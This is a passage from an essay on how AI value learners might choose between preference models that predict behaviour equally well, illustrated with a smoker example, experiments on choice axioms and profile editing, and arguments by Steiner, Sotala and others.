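Later studies found less support for the axioms. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data and repeated the test of the contraction property on 451 people. They found evidence that people regard violations of contraction and transitivity as mistakes, but no such evidence for the other four axioms. They suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of the more complicated axioms, even when someone points them out.

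Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the absurd rules had made the standard ones look better than they deserved. They left out the absurd rules, let people reconsider all their choices, and chose lotteries that someone might have a good reason to rank the "wrong" way. In this example, one random draw determines what both lotteries pay:

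| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of paying €30, but the first has a 62% chance of paying at least €9, against 58% for the second, so dominance requires choosing the first. But taking the first carries a 20% chance of winning nothing when the second would have paid €30, and a person may choose the second to avoid regretting that outcome.

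Herweg and colleagues found that about 70% of the violations with a clear interpretation were intentional, meaning that people kept their choices and ultimately rejected the axiom. The other 30% or so were mistakes. The two designs differ in several ways, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most. But whether people endorse a rule seems to depend partly on whether an experimenter has shown them a reason to break it. A good test would include such reasons, along with some absurd rules to measure how readily people endorse any rule they are shown.

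### Editing one's own profile

A more direct test of endorsement is to show people what a model has inferred about them and let them correct it. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, point out that any two options differ in countless ways. If a student chooses Brown University over Penn State, most people would guess that she wants small classes, not that she likes names near the start of the alphabet. The researchers had a language model suggest reasons for choices and condense them into ten dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas and emotional depth for films. They fitted each participant's preferences using only those dimensions. This predicted choices left out of the fitting better than using ten random dimensions did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 points for films.

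Each participant made 20 choices: 450 people chose between responses to moral dilemmas, and 449 chose between films. After each choice, some participants saw three statements about their likes, inferred from that choice. One group could keep or delete each statement, and another could move it along a five-step scale from "prefer to skip" to "love". The table compares models that used these edits with models that used only the choices. Approval is the participants' average preference for the summary based on their edits, on a six-point scale where positive numbers favour that summary.

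| Task and type of edit | Change in accuracy | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, keep or delete | +4.5 points | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, five-step scale | +2.3 points | +0.64 |
| Films, keep or delete | −0.7 points | +1.07 |
| Films, five-step scale | +2.6 points | +1.37 |

Edits improved accuracy in three of the four cases, and they helped most when the model had seen few choices. So people know something about their preferences that a short record of their choices doesn't show. But when film-goers could only keep or delete statements, their edits didn't improve accuracy, and they still clearly preferred the edited summary. This is unsurprising, because the summary drew on statements they had just approved.

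Flattery would produce the same pattern. A man who thinks of himself as a lover of serious drama may welcome a profile that describes him that way, then choose an action film. The profile's low accuracy doesn't prove it wrong, since he might watch action films against his considered preference, as someone trying to quit smoking might still smoke. But Wojtowicz and colleagues asked which film people would rather watch right now, and his choice is better evidence of that than his agreement with the profile.

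Software can't remove self-deception just by learning to recognise it. *Normative assumptions* considers training a system on a database of lies and half-truths, but objects that people would have to label the database. Someone who misleads others by saying "I am not racist" can also mislead them by labelling that statement as true. If other people do the labelling, the labels will depend on their biases about whom to believe.

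One remedy is to use Nielsen and Rehbeck's control and show people false profiles as well. If the smoker approves of a profile of a woman who longs to quit, and a month later approves equally of a profile of a woman who enjoys every cigarette, her approval is weak evidence that either profile is accurate.

### Changing the person to fit the model

A model's fit can also improve because the person has changed. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people choose as a model assumes they do. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains AI systems on people's judgements.) The participants learned a game in which a delivery vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. The participants then compared pairs of short paths.

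In one model, people prefer the path that earns more points. In another, they prefer the path with less regret, where regret is how far the path's moves fall short of the best possible play. A path that collects a coin while heading away from the destination might earn more points but also have more regret.

The researchers tried three ways to move people towards each model:

- Displaying each path's points or regret made the answers fit the corresponding model significantly better, although nobody told participants to use the numbers.
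- Training people to calculate one of the two quantities also worked, with ten people per group. In a new game, the training carried over for points but not for regret.
- Changing the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" had a small but significant effect. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect in this game.

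Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they changed how people express their preferences without changing the underlying reward function. This is plausible in the game, where the researchers had taught everyone what each outcome was worth. Outside a game, people aren't given such values, so an observer couldn't easily tell whether training had changed what they wanted or only how they answered. Better fit also didn't always lead to better inferences. After people learned to compare paths by points, their answers fitted a points-based model much better, but the rewards inferred from those answers produced worse play than rewards inferred from untrained people's answers.

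Describing someone's preferences to her may change them too. *How People Use Social Information to Find out What to Want* models people who are unsure how much they care about the future and who treat another person's preferences as evidence about their own. Suppose that u is the variance of someone's uncertainty about her own discounting, and σ² is the variance of individuals within the group she identifies with. On learning another member's preference, she moves towards it by the fraction

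u / (u + 2σ²).

If u is 2 and σ² is 1, she moves halfway, while someone who is certain of her preference doesn't move at all. A profile written by software could plausibly have a similar effect. A woman unsure whether she likes serious films may read in her profile that she does, start choosing them, and so make the profile accurate and acceptable to her. Her approval would then be poor evidence that the profile was right when she first read it.

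### What regret shows

The smoker has never seen a profile of herself, but she often regrets a cigarette. *Normative assumptions* treats regret as one of the main reasons people think they want something, usually the opposite of what they regret. It distinguishes regretting an outcome from regretting one's own decision. "I knew it was wrong when I lit it" suggests that she was partly irrational, whereas "I wish I didn't have this cough" doesn't. If we assume stated regret is accurate, the lapsing-quitter model has a clear advantage.

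The timing of regret makes that assumption risky. Suppose a cigarette gives her pleasure worth 10 today and a cough tomorrow. If the cough is a loss of 6, the cigarette is worth smoking, since she gains 4 overall. If the cough is a loss of 15, she loses 5 overall, but she may smoke anyway, because hyperbolic discounting reduces tomorrow's 15 to 7.5 today. By the next morning only the cough remains, so she may say "I shouldn't have" in both cases, although only the second cigarette was a mistake.

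A friend deciding whether to model a smoker as contented or as a lapsing quitter should ask about her regrets when she is neither craving a cigarette nor coughing, and when her sister isn't there. He should remind her of the pleasure of smoking as well as the drawbacks, and also ask about the cigarettes she turned down. If she regrets those as much as the ones she smoked, her regret isn't evidence for either model. If she regrets only the ones she smoked, and says she knew better at the time, that is probably the best evidence he will get that she is a lapsing quitter. The contented-smoker model could still predict all these answers if it assumed that she likes to sound remorseful. To reject it, he has to assume that what she says in such a calm moment counts as her own verdict on her smoking.

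## How criteria are justified and what to do when they conflict

A criterion for choosing between models that predict equally well needs support other than predictive success. Suppose two models make the same predictions about a smoker, but in one she is content to smoke and in the other she wants to quit and keeps lapsing. Giving her calm judgment more weight than her smoking favors the second model, but doesn't improve the predictions. Past success can't support the criterion either. Physicists who prefer simple theories can point out that such theories have predicted well before, but no lapsing-quitter model has ever out-predicted a contented-smoker model of the same policy.

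People have tried to justify criteria for preference models by appealing to the purpose of the model, the meaning of the word "preference", judgments we already accept about particular cases, or the wishes of the person being modelled.

### What the model is for

One possible justification for a criterion is that models that meet it are more useful. This assumes that somebody has a use for the model, that meeting the criterion makes the model better for that use, and that the use is worthwhile.

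Kaj Sotala, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed eight such requirements in a blog post, *Desiderata for a model of human values*. The most important was that the model should help engineers build AI systems aligned with people's interests, and the other seven were arguably special cases of it. Sotala applied the list to *Inferring Human Values for Safe AGI Design* (Sezener, 2015), which treats a person as an agent maximising a sum of rewards. Software would search for the program that generates those rewards, initially assuming that shorter programs are more probable.

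| Requirement | What the model should do | Sotala's verdict on Sezener's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | Help engineers build aligned AI | Yes, if correct, though software could only approximate the formula |
| Psychologically realistic | Fit what we know about people | Doubtful, since the brain seems to have several valuation systems |
| Testable | Make clear predictions | No, too general |
| Functional | Explain how values drive behaviour | Arguably not, since the rewards are a black box |
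| Integrated | Fit with psychology, economics and other fields | Not yet |
| Conflicts | Represent an addict who wants a drug and wants not to want it | Apparently not |
| Changing values | Predict how values will change | No, the reward function is fixed |
| New situations | Extend old values to new dilemmas | No obvious way |

A test for young children shows why Sotala wanted a model to represent conflicts. A child points at either a tray with five treats or a tray with two, and gets the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule. If their choices defined their preferences, these children would prefer fewer treats.

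Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, revised the list into four tests of whether a model is correct and four of whether it is useful. The two new tests were that the model should fit psychologically unusual people and that it should be able to represent any value, however idiosyncratic. Sezener's proposal did somewhat better against the revised list than it had before. Sotala accepted that its reward program could in principle represent changing values and might also represent inner conflict, but doubted that a preference for short programs would lead to the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann later supported that doubt by proving that a sensible account and its flipped version are almost equally short. The change in Sotala's marks shows that applying a requirement like "suited for modelling changing values" takes a lot of judgement.

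These requirements do little to separate the smoker models. Realism and testability largely concern predictions, which are the same for all four. The requirement about conflicts comes closest, because it excludes any method that can't represent internal conflict. But it doesn't imply that this woman has such a conflict, and a method that could represent both a contented smoker and a lapsing quitter would satisfy it.

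The main difficulty is that usefulness depends on the purpose. A clinic that wants fewer smokers can count how many of its patients quit, and may find the lapsing-quitter model very useful. A tobacco company may find the contented-smoker model just as useful. If the purpose is to serve the smoker's own interests, checking which model does so requires already knowing whether she is better off smoking, which the model was supposed to reveal.

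Needing a feature in a model also doesn't mean that the person has anything corresponding to it. An adviser who needs a complete ranking from a woman torn between two careers can produce one, but it may mislead him, just as an average arrival time of half past nine would mislead a traveller whose train always comes at either nine or ten.

### What the word means

Another defence of a criterion is that a model that fails it doesn't describe preferences at all. Lewis defended his constraints on interpretation this way, and the argument works well against the inverted model. But as the "want*" example showed, defining something doesn't show that it matters. The word "preference" also has several meanings, and each suggests a different criterion.

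Steiner, in *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, distinguishes three things that "a smoker wants to quit" might mean. She might be willing to take a pill that would stop her smoking. She might have certain feelings and ways of talking. Or, if she were training a superhuman AI, she might try to change its code so that it didn't count smoking among her real preferences. Steiner thinks these share a pattern but no essence. A smoker could easily do one without the others, such as talking movingly about quitting but refusing the pill.

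People also conflate wanting and liking in ordinary speech, although, as Sotala points out, the two depend on different processes in the brain, and experimenters can suppress either without affecting the other. A woman who craves cigarettes she no longer enjoys prefers to smoke if preferring means wanting, but not if it means liking. Sotala focused on liking because wanting without liking seems closer to a compulsion, and called this a preliminary conjecture. The choice seems sensible, but it rests on a judgement about compulsions rather than on the meaning of "preference".

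### Adjusting criteria and cases to each other

Reflective equilibrium, a method named by the philosopher John Rawls, openly uses such judgements. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) describes someone who starts with her own views on a subject and tries to systematise them in a few principles. Where her views and the principles conflict, she revises one or the other, going back and forth until they fit.

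Here the principles would be criteria for models, and the views would be verdicts on cases. Suppose a theorist starts with the criterion that an influence is a bias if the person would act in advance to block it. This works for the smoker who switches to tea, but it also counts the generosity of the man who avoids the beggar as a bias. The theorist can accept that verdict, or he can amend the criterion to also require that, after thinking it over, the person would still be glad to have blocked the influence. He then tests the amended criterion on the rude chocolate seller and other cases.

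The method assumes that some verdicts deserve trust before anyone has a theory, and that agreement between verdicts and criteria is a reason to accept both. Rawls trusted only considered judgements, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes as those of someone who is well informed, isn't frightened or upset, and has nothing to gain from the answer. The friend followed similar rules when he waited to ask about regret until the smoker was neither craving a cigarette nor coughing.

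One objection is that this is circular, because the verdicts support the criterion and the criterion then supports the verdicts. Most defenders accept the circularity, since the alternatives are an endless chain of reasons or a belief that needs no reason. As a safeguard, the philosopher Norman Daniels proposed that any background theory should have independent support. Suppose the theorist wants to ignore choices triggered by a cue, and cites the theory that addictive substances make the brain exaggerate what a cue predicts. If his only evidence for that theory were that cigarettes after coffee look like mistakes, the theory would add no support to his verdict on the smoker. Measurements of dopamine would give the theory independent support.

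People who start from different verdicts may also finish in different places. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, tested this with simulated reasoners. Each reasoner could accept, reject or leave open seven sentences connected by logical arguments, and adjusted its theory and its commitments in turn to raise the score

0.55 × account + 0.35 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness.

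Account measures how well the commitments fit the theory, systematicity measures how much the theory implies for its size, and faithfulness measures how close the commitments stay to the original ones.

In one example, the reasoner begins with three verdicts. A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Nobody may push a man in front of the trolley to save the five. A judge may not frame an innocent person to save five hostages. The reasoner then adopts the principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone. This principle implies the verdicts on pushing and framing but contradicts the one on diverting, so the reasoner gives that one up. A different theory might have let it keep that verdict.

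Freivogel ran the reflective equilibrium process from two random starting points for each of 13,000 sets of arguments. The two starting points did not always lead to the same result, but the process increased agreement between them. Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium can justify more than one view, but not just any view. The sentences in these runs were meaningless symbols, so the results show what the method can do in principle, not how far two people arguing about a smoker would converge.

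Even one person revising her own views can settle on bad ones. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* points out that the process ends when her views no longer give her any urge to change them, whatever views she started with. Because dropping a value is easier than balancing it against another, an error along the way can produce a stable result too early, and a dropped value rarely comes back. An observer who stopped counting what the smoker says about quitting would find her behaviour consistent, and so would have no reason to start counting her words again. One remedy is to stay close to the original views. A commenter suggested another remedy, forbidding changes that make a person's morality simpler.

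### How she wants others to see her

Steiner's defence of a criterion is that people want others to model them in that way. An older hope was that some "right" model of people, trained only to predict them, would learn their values automatically. *training human models is an unsolved problem* suggests that there is probably no such model, because any model flexible enough to learn human values could also predict people without thinking about them as people do. Steiner's argument, set out mainly in *Goodhart*, goes roughly like this:

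1. A person is a physical system that several models can describe acceptably, and no fact makes one of them the true account of her values.
2. Anyone who infers her values still has to choose a model.
3. People have meta-preferences about that choice, and there is no higher standard by which to judge it.
4. So their wanting a certain kind of model is reason enough to use it, with "no deep justification needed".

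People who think preferences are real mental states will reject the first step. Steiner challenges them to write down exactly how their favourite method models a person, explain why that is good, and compare it with reasonable alternatives. The challenge is fair, but difficulty in meeting it wouldn't prove that there is no fact about what a person prefers.

The argument is also circular, as Steiner admits, because software has to interpret people before it can learn how they want to be interpreted. Suppose the smoker says, "Go by what I say, not by what I do." Software that takes her words at face value will keep doing so. Software that goes only by her actions will conclude that she likes to sound sincere, and will keep ignoring what she says. Even software that takes her to mean the opposite of everything she says will infer that she doesn't want to be believed, and will keep reversing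 her words.

If she had said "Go by what I do", the software that relied on her words would have switched to relying on her actions. A method can therefore fail by its own standard, but the test is too easy to pass, since the three methods in the example all pass it and contradict one another. The result depends mostly on which method we start with, so that choice needs some other defence, such as our judgment that people usually mean what they say.

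In a discussion of *Partial solutions which likely do not work in the limit*, one commenter accepts that such a process has many stable end points, but thinks many of them are good and suspects that any process with only one is unfairly biased toward it. A respondent argues that the danger lies in starting a process one doesn't understand. The respondent would trust humans to deliberate in a box for thousands of years, but not a series of language models to deliberate for as long and decide how to train their successors.

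Steiner illustrates the difference with water running downhill. The water may stop in a nearby lake, which stands for a person who is still recognisable but has somewhat revised and more consistent preferences, or it may run down the Mississippi to the ocean, where rivers from many places end up and you can no longer tell where the water came from.

Some people also want others to model them in terrible ways, as when a fanatic wants his doubts treated as weakness. *conditional meta preferences* distinguishes people who would want to keep a belief whatever the evidence from those who would want to give it up if acting on it led to disaster. A smoker might similarly ask her friends to take her wish to quit seriously unless the doctors turn out to be wrong about tobacco. Such conditional wishes deserve more weight because the facts can correct them.

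### A short rule for complicated wants

Armstrong's example of an agent with readable code shows why a starting method doesn't need to contain a complete description of human values. If it did, nobody could write the method down, let alone defend it.

A normative assumption can be written as a program that searches the agent's code for two functions. The first takes the history so far and returns a number. The second takes the first function and the same history and returns an action. If the program finds both and can verify that the agent always acts by running the second on the first, it returns the first as the agent's reward function. Otherwise, it returns a reward of zero for everything. The program is the same length whether the reward function takes up ten lines or ten million.

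The search would fail on a human brain because it has no such tidy parts, and would report that the person wants nothing. Even for software, no program can perform the check on all possible code. Armstrong hopes for a longer assumption tailored to human beings, even if it gives absurd answers about everything else. Such an assumption might be short enough for people to examine and argue about, but its shortness wouldn't justify it, because an equally simple program could find the same number-giving part and report the negative of its numbers.

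### Where acceptable models agree

When two well-defended criteria favour different models, we don't always have to choose between the models. The contented-smoker and lapsing-quitter models differ on cigarettes, but both can include the woman's preference for dry feet and her enjoyment of her sister's visits, so a friend who offers her a lift home in the rain doesn't need to know which model is right.

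Steiner uses agreement of this kind to explain a domain of validity. One could attach the domain to a single model as a warning, much as physicists warn that Newton's mechanics fails at speeds close to that of light. Or one could compare models, and say that the domain is wherever the acceptable ones broadly agree. To make this exact, let v_m(s,a) be how good action a is for the person in situation s according to model m. Then s is inside the domain if

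|v_m(s,a) − v_n(s,a)| ≤ ε

for every available action a and every pair of acceptable models m and n, where ε is the largest disagreement we are willing to ignore. The values have to agree, and not only the predictions. If two models always predict the same behaviour but disagree sharply about what somebody wants in a certain situation, that situation is outside the domain.

The domain in which the models agree therefore depends on which models we accept. It would include almost no situations if we accepted the inverted model, which disagrees with the others about nearly everything, and every situation if we accepted only one model. Someone who hopes to avoid arguments about criteria by acting only where the models agree still needs criteria for choosing the models.

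Outside the domain, Steiner would give the pessimistic models more weight. One simple way to do this is to subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the average. The ten ratings of the diner's unfamiliar meal have a standard deviation of about 299, so subtracting a third of it lowers their average from 101.8 to about 2, well below the other dish's 9.

Steiner thinks that none of the models is the true one. In the strange situations where the models give different results, Steiner expects us to find that the notion of human preferences has broken down, not that there is some indescribable paradise.

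A commenter objected that sometimes every option is outside the domain, because the future differs from the past. Sotala gives the example of American law, which once held that a landowner controlled everything above his land to an indefinite height. After the aeroplane was invented, a flight across the country could have involved countless trespasses. Congress declared the air a public highway, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala takes this to show that a model of values should contain the reasons people care about owning land. Anyone who knew those reasons could see that the change would do landowners little harm and let everybody fly.

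Sotala's requirement about new situations conflicts with Steiner's caution, because an adviser who gave most weight to the most pessimistic account of what landowners wanted might have kept the aeroplanes on the ground. A reasonable compromise is to be more cautious about steps that are harder to undo. Congress could have changed the law back, but if software reshaped people's preferences, there might be nobody left who wanted to reverse the change.

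### The lock-box

The friend can't avoid the disagreement when deciding what to do about the smoker's cigarettes. Suppose he can leave her alone, offer her a timed lockbox that she is free to ignore, or take her cigarettes away. The table gives invented values for each action under the two models, and the friend's regret in each case.

| Action | Value if contented | Value if lapsing | Regret if contented | Regret if lapsing | Largest regret |
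|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Offer the lock-box | 9 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Remove her cigarettes | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The lock-box's largest regret is only 2, though it isn't the best action under either model. It is also the best choice for someone who judges each action only by the lower of its two values. Tossing a coin between the other two actions would give an expected regret of 5 under both models.

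A friend who prefers to average would usually agree. If he gives the lapsing-quitter model a probability of q, leaving her alone has an expected value of 10 − 10q, the lock-box 9 − q, and removing the cigarettes 10q. The lock-box is best whenever q is between 1/9 and 9/11 (about 11% to 82%), so he and the brother could disagree strongly about her and still both choose the lock-box.

All this assumes that a point means the same amount of good in both models. Behaviour can't establish that, because rescaling someone's rewards doesn't change her choices. Suppose a point in the lapsing-quitter model is worth k points in the contented-smoker model. The lock-box has the smallest maximum regret only if k is between 0.1 and 5. If k is 6, its maximum regret rises to 12, while the maximum regret of removing the cigarettes is still 10. The table sets the best action in each model to 10 and the worst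 to 0, which assumes that a contented smoker has as much at stake as a woman desperate to quit. *Goodhart* lists comparing preferences across different ways of describing the world as an unsolved problem.

Minimising regret can also make the friend inconsistent. Suppose he could also send her to a strict residential clinic, worth −5 if she is contented and 20 if she is lapsing. The best possible result if she is lapsing is now 20, so the largest regret rises to 12 for the lock-box and 20 for leaving her alone. It is 15 for the clinic and still 10 for removing her cigarettes, so he would remove them. If the clinic then closed, he would go back to the lock-box. He would then break the contraction property, as Sen's polite diner did, but without good manners as a reason.

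### Are preferences the wrong thing to infer?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a model of preferences leaves out what matters most about people's values. In their account, a preference only ranks two options, without including the reasons for the ranking. People construct preferences from reasons, which involve richer concepts, such as health, honesty and beauty, that both describe a thing and judge it.

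They propose modelling a decision in three stages. In the evaluation stage, the smoker might judge a cigarette separately by how pleasant it is, what it does to her lungs and whether smoking it would make her a liar to her sister. In the commensuration stage, she weighs these judgements against one another as far as she can, though some options may remain unranked. In the decision stage, she acts on the result. Habit can let her skip stages. Before she has weighed her judgements, she may not have an overall preference to report.

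Reasons should also be a better guide to new situations. If the corner shop starts selling electronic cigarettes, a record of when the smoker had cigarettes won't help much in predicting whether she would welcome one. It would help more to know that she worries about her lungs and enjoys having something to do with her hands over coffee. Li (2026) reviews the debate in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* and warns that software aligned with values without the reasons behind them may adopt norms that come from manipulation or addiction. If the smoker is trying to quit and has lapsed, counting each cigarette as evidence that she favours smoking would be a mistake of this kind.

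The best reply to this challenge is that modeling reasons leaves the same ambiguity. The smoker may light up because pleasure outweighs health for her, or health may outweigh pleasure but coffee may disrupt the decision stage. A model with three adjustable stages has at least as many ways to fit her policy as one with a planner and a reward function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that decisions alone may not reveal enough about people's concepts, and suggest taking the meanings of words like "healthy" from language models. This could help software identify what she is worried about, but not how much weight her worry carries.

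They also acknowledge that any way of representing preferences involves a compromise. A list comparing every possible history of the universe with every other could express nearly any preference, but it would be impossibly long and almost useless in a new situation. Reward functions are popular partly because they are compact. Li notes that alternatives that require communities to work out and state their values together may favour those with better means of holding such discussions.

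Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose resource rationality as a criterion for interpreting people. It assumes that people make sensible use of limited time and thought, and they suggest that it may avoid the ambiguity that makes simplicity fail as a criterion. It counts against the inverted model, since working hard to get what one hates is a poor use of effort. It also gives more weight to decisions that follow longer deliberation, which would favour the lapsing-quitter model if the smoker lights up without thinking but has thought hard about quitting. However, resource rationality also explains habits as a way to save planning effort, so an unthinking cigarette could be an efficient way for a contented smoker to get what she wants.

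They defend this criterion on the grounds that applying it means trying to make sense of people as rational creatures, while forgiving their mistakes, instead of treating them as mere physical phenomena. The argument has some force because many people would like others to see them that way, but it is the kind of support that Steiner offers for meta-preferences. The friend could learn a great deal by asking the smoker for her reasons, but he would still have to decide whether the weight she gives to pleasure when she has her morning coffee reflects her judgement or a lapse in it.
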